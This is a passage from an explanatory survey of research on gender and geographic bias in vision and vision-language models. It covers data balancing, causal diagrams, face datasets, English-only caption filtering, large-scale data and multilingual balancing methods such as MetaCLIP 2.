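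Adversarial training worked better than balancing the data. The researchers trained a second model to predict gender from the first model's internal representation of each picture, and rewarded the first model for making this difficult. Without balancing, this reduced amplification to 4.6 points for COCO and 6.6 for imSitu, with little loss of accuracy. Adding balancing reduced it further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but accuracy fell because there was less training data.

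Alabdulmohsin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested M4 on predicting from census records whether someone had a high income. M4 cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income from 18.6 to 9.1 percentage points. Methods that intervened during or after training cut it to about one point, but led to somewhat more errors.

### Two causal diagrams

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) argue that whether balancing works depends on how the features of a picture are connected. They draw these connections as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects.

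Balancing works if a hidden cause, such as social custom, influences both job and gender, and each of these affects a different part of the picture. Job might affect whether a stethoscope appears, for example, while gender affects the face. Balancing breaks the link between job and gender. The face then contains no information about the job, so using it would not help a model predict the job.

Balancing can fail when a third factor, such as whether the scene is a home, is linked to both job and gender and also affects part of the picture, such as whether there are children in the background. Balancing job against gender leaves these links in place, so the model can still use the children as a clue. The cooking example has this problem, and the 42 proxies were an attempt to deal with it.

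The researchers tested both diagrams with pictures of handwritten digits. The model had to tell small digits from large ones, and coloured noise at the top of each picture stood in for gender. They measured accuracy on new pictures in which colour was unrelated to the digit, both overall and for the combination of digit and colour with the lowest accuracy.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Hardest combination |
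|---|---|---|
| Colour linked with digit | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a third factor | 65% | 56% |

The third factor was a green cross whose position was linked to both the digit and the colour. In another test, the colour depended partly on the digit, much as a nurse's uniform might depend on both job and gender, and accuracy for the hardest combination was zero even after balancing.

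Adding a second remedy can make results worse. When Schrouff and colleagues also penalised the model for relying on colour, it seemed to rely entirely on the green cross, and accuracy for the hardest combination fell to chance. So the combination of remedies that worked best for Wang and colleagues may not work elsewhere.

Researchers rarely have a diagram of how the attributes in real pictures are related. In a collection of celebrity photographs, about half of the women and 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing the training data raised a model's accuracy at detecting blond hair in its weakest group from 31% to 67%, still below its overall accuracy of 84%. The researchers suspect a third factor explains the remaining gap, but they couldn't identify it.

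### Face datasets with equal groups

Balancing is simpler when a model only has to guess gender from a face, since there are no occupations to consider. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into BalancedFace, meant to contain similar numbers of people in 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same kind of model on FairFace, UTKFace and BalancedFace separately.

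The model trained on FairFace recognised 65.0% of Black women as women, compared with 84.5% of East Asian women. With BalancedFace, the figures were 72.1% and 81.0%. The largest gap between racial groups of women fell from 19.5 to 8.9 percentage points, partly because the model did worse on East Asian women. Among men, the largest gap fell only from 7.9 to 6.5 points.

The BalancedFace model was still less accurate for older women than for older men, recognising 63.2% of women aged 60 to 69 and 85.5% of men that age. Its figure for women was higher than the FairFace model's 57.9% but lower than the UTKFace model's 68.0%. Balancing the training data therefore didn't produce equal accuracy, and it didn't always improve on less balanced data.

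These comparisons are also uncertain because Bahiru and colleagues tested each model on pictures held back from its own dataset. A model could seem fairer because its test pictures were different. Testing all three on the same pictures would have avoided this.

Balancing by hand also requires labels for every face, which are expensive. In *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used a biased model's own guesses instead, a method they call pseudo-balancing:

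1. The model guesses the gender of unlabelled faces from FairFace.
2. The program keeps the guesses in which the model is most confident.
3. It selects equal numbers of supposed men and supposed women.
4. The model trains on these guesses, and the process repeats.

The team tested the model on mostly East Asian faces. At first, it correctly classified 97.9% of the men and only 48.6% of the women. After pseudo-balancing, it correctly classified 82.4% of the men and 77.3% of the women. The same process without the third step gave 97.4% and 54.1%, so choosing equal numbers accounted for most of the change.

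The accuracy gap between men and women shrank by about 90%, from 49 points to 5. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 44.17%, but that figure is the percentage-point rise in the ratio of the lower accuracy to the higher one. A little over a third of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy on men, whose error rate rose from 2% to 18%.

Pseudo-balancing can also reduce accuracy. When all the unlabelled faces belonged to East Asian women, accuracy for women was 74.6% without the third step and 44.1% with it. Every supposed man in that collection was a woman, so choosing equal numbers of supposed men and women made half of the training labels wrong.

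True labels worked much better. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on FairFace with its true labels, then on a mixture that included faces from the same collection as the test. The model was then correct for 96.2% of both men and women. With suitable data, it could be equally accurate for both groups without becoming much less accurate for men.

In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues had annotators record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet. They decided that publishing these labels would be unethical, since a person's appearance may not match their identity. Instead, they planned a website where users could choose each group's share of the pictures in a category and receive a matching set without seeing the labels.

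Yang and colleagues also found that most of ImageNet's categories for people weren't worth balancing. Of 2,832 categories, they judged 1,593 potentially offensive and only 158 of the rest recognisable by sight. No one can tell by sight that a person is a philanthropist, for example, so even a balanced set of "philanthropist" images would mainly teach a model what annotators imagine philanthropists look like.

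### Models that can talk about pictures

Newer systems often answer questions about pictures by connecting an image model to a large language model, so balancing the image–text data might fix only part of the problem. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced how a person's gender affects answers about their occupation in LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind. The effect grew through the language model's layers but stayed flat through the layers that process the picture. In a newer version, LLaVA-NeXT, the picture layers contributed more, so the best place to intervene may vary between models.

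A model can also learn a stereotype and then give an answer that contradicts it. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, such as workers seen from behind. When pressed to choose, the models tended to answer "male", even for jobs with a strong female stereotype, though their internal representations often leaned towards "female" in the same cases. Removing the link between women and nursing from the data wouldn't necessarily change the models' tendency to answer "male".

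These studies measured bias without testing data balancing as a remedy. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) instead changes how a trained model chooses its words as it answers. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's overall score for gender and occupation bias from 23.2% to 7.9%. The method avoids retraining, but developers have to apply it to every answer.

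Skewed data can still matter after training, because users often include examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that examples showing one gender shifted six models' captions and pronouns towards that gender and made them less accurate for the other. Choosing the examples most similar to the picture being captioned didn't help, because they reproduced the imbalance of the collection they came from. Replacing the examples' real pictures with generated ones, while keeping their captions, reduced the bias without making the models' captions worse.

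## English-only filtering and pictures from poorer households

Developers of CLIP-style models often keep only pictures with English captions, which removes many pictures from places where people write in other languages. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a model's ability to recognise objects and landmarks around the world.

Image data with English captions cover the world very unevenly. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions mentioning any of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three large datasets and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to, if any. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures they could match to a country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated with the size of its economy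 at 0.82. In Spanish captions from one of the datasets, South America's share was 26.4%, so the language a developer keeps has a large effect on which places appear in a model's training data.

### Three versions of one dataset

Pouget and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used WebLI, Google's collection of captioned pictures from the web. They prepared three versions:

1. An English version, with only the pictures that had English captions.
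2. A global version, with captions in all languages.
3. A translated version, with the same pictures as the global one but with every caption machine-translated into English.

They trained three models on each version, from different random starting points, and every model saw 10 billion image–text pairs.

Comparing only the English and global versions would mix two effects. A model trained on the global version gets pictures from more of the world, but it also has to learn many languages, which leaves less training in English, the language of most test labels. The translated version separates these effects. Its captions are all in English, so its advantage over the English version must come from the pictures and what their captions describe. It has the same pictures as the global version, so any difference in performance between the translated and global versions comes from language.

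### Landmarks, stoves and toothbrushes

In most of the tests, the model had to choose the label that best fitted a picture. Four of them used pictures from many parts of the world:

- Dollar Street has photographs of household items from 63 countries, with each household's monthly income.
- The landmark test has 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries.
- GeoDE has everyday objects photographed by people in six world regions.
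- MaRVL has concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the difference between the translated version and the English one in percentage points. All these differences are statistically significant.

| Test | English | Global | Translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
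| MaRVL | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
| Dollar Street | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
| GeoDE | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | −5.28 |

Landmark recognition improved most, probably because a model can hardly name a building that is not in its training data. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. With untranslated captions, the gain on landmarks was only 2.34 points, so learning from captions in many languages lowered the global model's score by about 3.3 points on a test with English labels.

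On MaRVL, accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin pictures but barely changed for the Tamil and Swahili ones, so removing the English filter doesn't help every region.

Pouget and colleagues also tested the part of the model that processes pictures on its own. They ran up to 25 example pictures from each country through it and fitted a simple linear formula to guess which country other pictures came from. On GeoDE, the formula was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model and 36.5% with the translated one. The test uses no captions, so the higher score shows that the picture-processing part had itself learned more about how places differ.

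On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly labelled 62.4% of pictures from households with more than $1,998 a month but only 29.9% of those from households with less than $200. The translated data reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Even if the whole reduction came from better accuracy on the poorest households' pictures, the model would still have mislabelled almost two thirds of them.

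Income and country overlap heavily in this test, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from poverty itself. The same object can look very different from one home to another. An app that describes household objects to blind people would make more mistakes in poorer homes, which is an allocative harm to users who rely on it.

### Why standard tests reward the skew

ImageNet and COCO, the tests on which the English-only models did better, consist mostly of Western pictures. About 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain, according to *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024). Keeping only pictures with English captions makes the training data more like these tests.

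Suppose an English filter raises accuracy on Western pictures by 3 points and lowers it on all others by 5. On a test with 80% Western pictures, the overall score rises by 1.4 points (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5), so a developer who checked only this test would keep the filter. On a test with equal numbers of Western and other pictures, the overall score falls by 1 point.

Testing a model in many languages doesn't solve this. Crossmodal-3600, a common multilingual benchmark, has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. When Pouget and colleagues used its English captions, or English translations of the other captions, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of model. They concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries; 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars.

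### Global data first, English last

To see whether a model could do well on both kinds of test, Pouget and colleagues switched between the English and translated versions partway through training. They also tried mixing extra English data into the translated version from the start.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated throughout | 49.5% | 68.2% |
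| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| English, then translated for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Equal mixture throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Training on global data first and English data last recovered almost all the lost ImageNet accuracy, and the model was still about two points better at recognizing landmarks than one trained only on English. The reverse order improved landmark recognition by a similar amount but lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost two points. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend starting with global data.

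The first order avoided the loss on ImageNet but gave up more than 60% of the gain on landmarks. In both orders, the data that came last had a large influence, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found for representation bias. The equal mixture was arguably a better compromise, since it kept about 80% of the landmark gain and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet. But it requires training a new model, whereas brief fine-tuning can take less than a twelfth as much compute.

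The paper also says that English-first models still lagged on culturally diverse tests after fine-tuning on global data, but this depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. When translated data was used for the last third of training, landmark accuracy reached 49.2%, almost the same as with translated data throughout. A half-point difference on this test is only about eight pictures, so it doesn't mean much.

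### What 100 billion examples add

Another possible remedy is to collect so much data that even rare subjects appear often. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built datasets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs without filtering for language or quality. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset. Training always ran for 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller datasets were repeated more often.

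This design tests variety separately from training length. If one picture in a billion shows a particular festival, the 10-billion dataset has about ten pictures of it, and a model trains on each ten times. The 100-billion dataset has about a hundred, and the model trains on each once.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest model.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
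| ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Matching pictures and captions, common languages | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| Matching pictures and captions, rare languages | 26.3% | 29.1% |

The extra data made no significant difference on the Western tests (p = 0.9) but significantly improved results on the culturally diverse ones (p = 0.002). The largest of these improvements were in guessing where a picture came from. Accuracy at naming household objects rose by only about a point in the largest model and fell slightly in the medium-sized one.

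Wang and colleagues also report that more data reduces gaps between groups. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst world regions did shrink for every model size. But the income gap on Dollar Street hardly changed, going from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the medium one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest. In the largest model, accuracy for the poorest households rose only from 33.9% to 34.1%.

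The rare languages were Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu, which together made up 0.8% of the data. The largest model found the right Telugu caption for 34.7% of pictures when trained on the bigger dataset, up from 26.9%. For Maori, which accounts for about one page in 100,000, accuracy stayed at around 1%.

When the team raised each of the seven rare languages to 1% of the training examples, the medium-sized model's average accuracy in them rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, and its accuracy in common languages fell by only 0.3 points. Ten times as much data had improved the same model's accuracy in the rare languages by less. But for Maori, reaching 1% meant showing the model the same small set of pages about a thousand times as often, and accuracy at finding the right picture for a caption rose only from 0.4% to 3.8%.

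### Quality filters that remove places

Many developers also discard pairs whose captions don't seem to fit their pictures, usually by scoring the match with an existing CLIP model. This can remove pictures of some places more than others, much as OpenAI's safety filters removed more pictures of women. If the scoring model was trained on few pictures of Turkish waterside houses, it may give a good caption for one a low score.

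Wang and colleagues compared three datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each. The first was a random sample of English pairs, the second contained the English pairs that a CLIP model scored highest, and the third contained pairs chosen by a filter trained on raw web data. The table shows accuracy after training on 30 billion examples.

| Data | Western tests, average | Landmarks | Dollar Street, naming objects | GeoDE, guessing the country |
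|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English sample | 76.8% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 31.2% |
| CLIP filter | 77.9% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 21.8% |
| Other filter | 76.6% | 29.8% | 52.9% | 13.2% |

The CLIP filter raised scores on Western tests by about one point but lowered them by two on landmarks, two on household objects and nine on guessing the country. The random sample was also in English, so language can't explain these losses. The other filter nearly halved landmark accuracy but improved the naming of household objects, which contradicts the paper's statement that all the filtered datasets did worse outside the Western tests. Filters differ in what they discard, and it takes more than one test to detect this.

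The income gap also needs to be read alongside accuracy. The CLIP filter narrowed the gap from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell more for the richest households (3.4 points) than for the poorest (0.8 points).

### Can foreign pictures improve English tests?

Nguyen and colleagues found that translated data improved ImageNet accuracy, which seems to contradict the loss of 2.13 points in *No Filter*. They started with a fixed pool of 128 million pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. A filter scored how well each caption fitted its picture, and the team trained small CLIP models on the highest-scoring pairs.

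| Pairs kept | Number | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with English captions | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Best with original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Best after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| The last two combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translation mattered mainly because it changed which pictures passed the filter. English pairs dominated the selection based on the original captions, but pairs from other languages made up the majority after translation. When the researchers kept the original selection and only translated its captions, ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4%, so having all the text in one language didn't produce the gain.

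The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the teams had different amounts of English data. Every model in the table above trained on 128 million examples, so the one limited to 16 million English pairs saw each pair eight times. Adding good non-English pairs replaced some of that repetition with new pictures. WebLI has about 10 billion pairs, and if a third of them are in English, as in the 100-billion dataset, the English-only models in *No Filter* had over 3 billion to learn from. There, non-English pairs mostly replaced useful English ones.

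Filtering may also contribute. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison with a quality filter and found that the ImageNet loss shrank to 0.64 points, which suggests that badly matched captions caused part of the loss. But this test used only a billion pairs, and the gain on landmarks also shrank, to 2.46 points. Neither team tested the main explanation directly by varying only the amount of English data.

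### Balancing each language separately

If foreign data hurt English tests by displacing English data, a developer could avoid the problem by adding foreign pairs and training for longer. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, did this with a method for balancing captions from the whole web. It works in four steps:

1. Build a separate list of concepts for each of more than 300 languages, from Wikipedia and multilingual dictionaries. Separate lists avoid confusion between words such as the German "mit" ("with") and the English abbreviation MIT.
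2. Identify the language of each caption and count how often each concept on that language's list appears.
3. Set a limit for each language, so that concepts below it supply the same share of matches everywhere, about 6%.
4. Keep every pair that mentions a concept below the limit, and sample the rest. A concept that appears ten times as often as the limit allows gets a one-in-ten chance.

A single limit for all languages would work badly. The English version of the method used a limit of 170,000 matches. Few concepts in a small language would reach that limit, so the most common subjects in that language would crowd out the rest.

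Chuang and colleagues increased the number of training examples in proportion to the added data, so the models didn't train on less English. Their larger model reached 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for one trained only on English. A smaller model still did worse with worldwide data, and they conclude that a model needs enough capacity to benefit. That can't be a general rule, because Nguyen and colleagues found gains with an even smaller model. Their conclusion may apply only when English data are already plentiful.

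MetaCLIP 2 also found the right caption for 64.3% of pictures on Crossmodal-3600, a record at the time. Since that benchmark didn't detect the differences between English-only and global training, the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles pictures of homes in poorer countries. The method balances concepts within each language but doesn't set a target for each country or income group. Spanish captions from Spain and Bolivia share one list of concepts, and pictures that nobody has put online with a caption are still missing from the training data.

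Other developers still train mostly on English. SigLIP 2's training data are 90% English, according to Chuang and colleagues. Even so, Tschannen and colleagues report that one of its smaller models found the right caption for 50.7% of pictures on Crossmodal-3600, up from 29.3% for the original SigLIP.

The French company Mistral released a newer multilingual model in November 2026. *Clipstral* (2026) compares it with 13 other models whose weights are public, and the Mistral model leads those with up to 4 billion parameters at matching pictures with captions in many languages. Google's TIPSv2, from the same year, does well at this in English but not in other languages.
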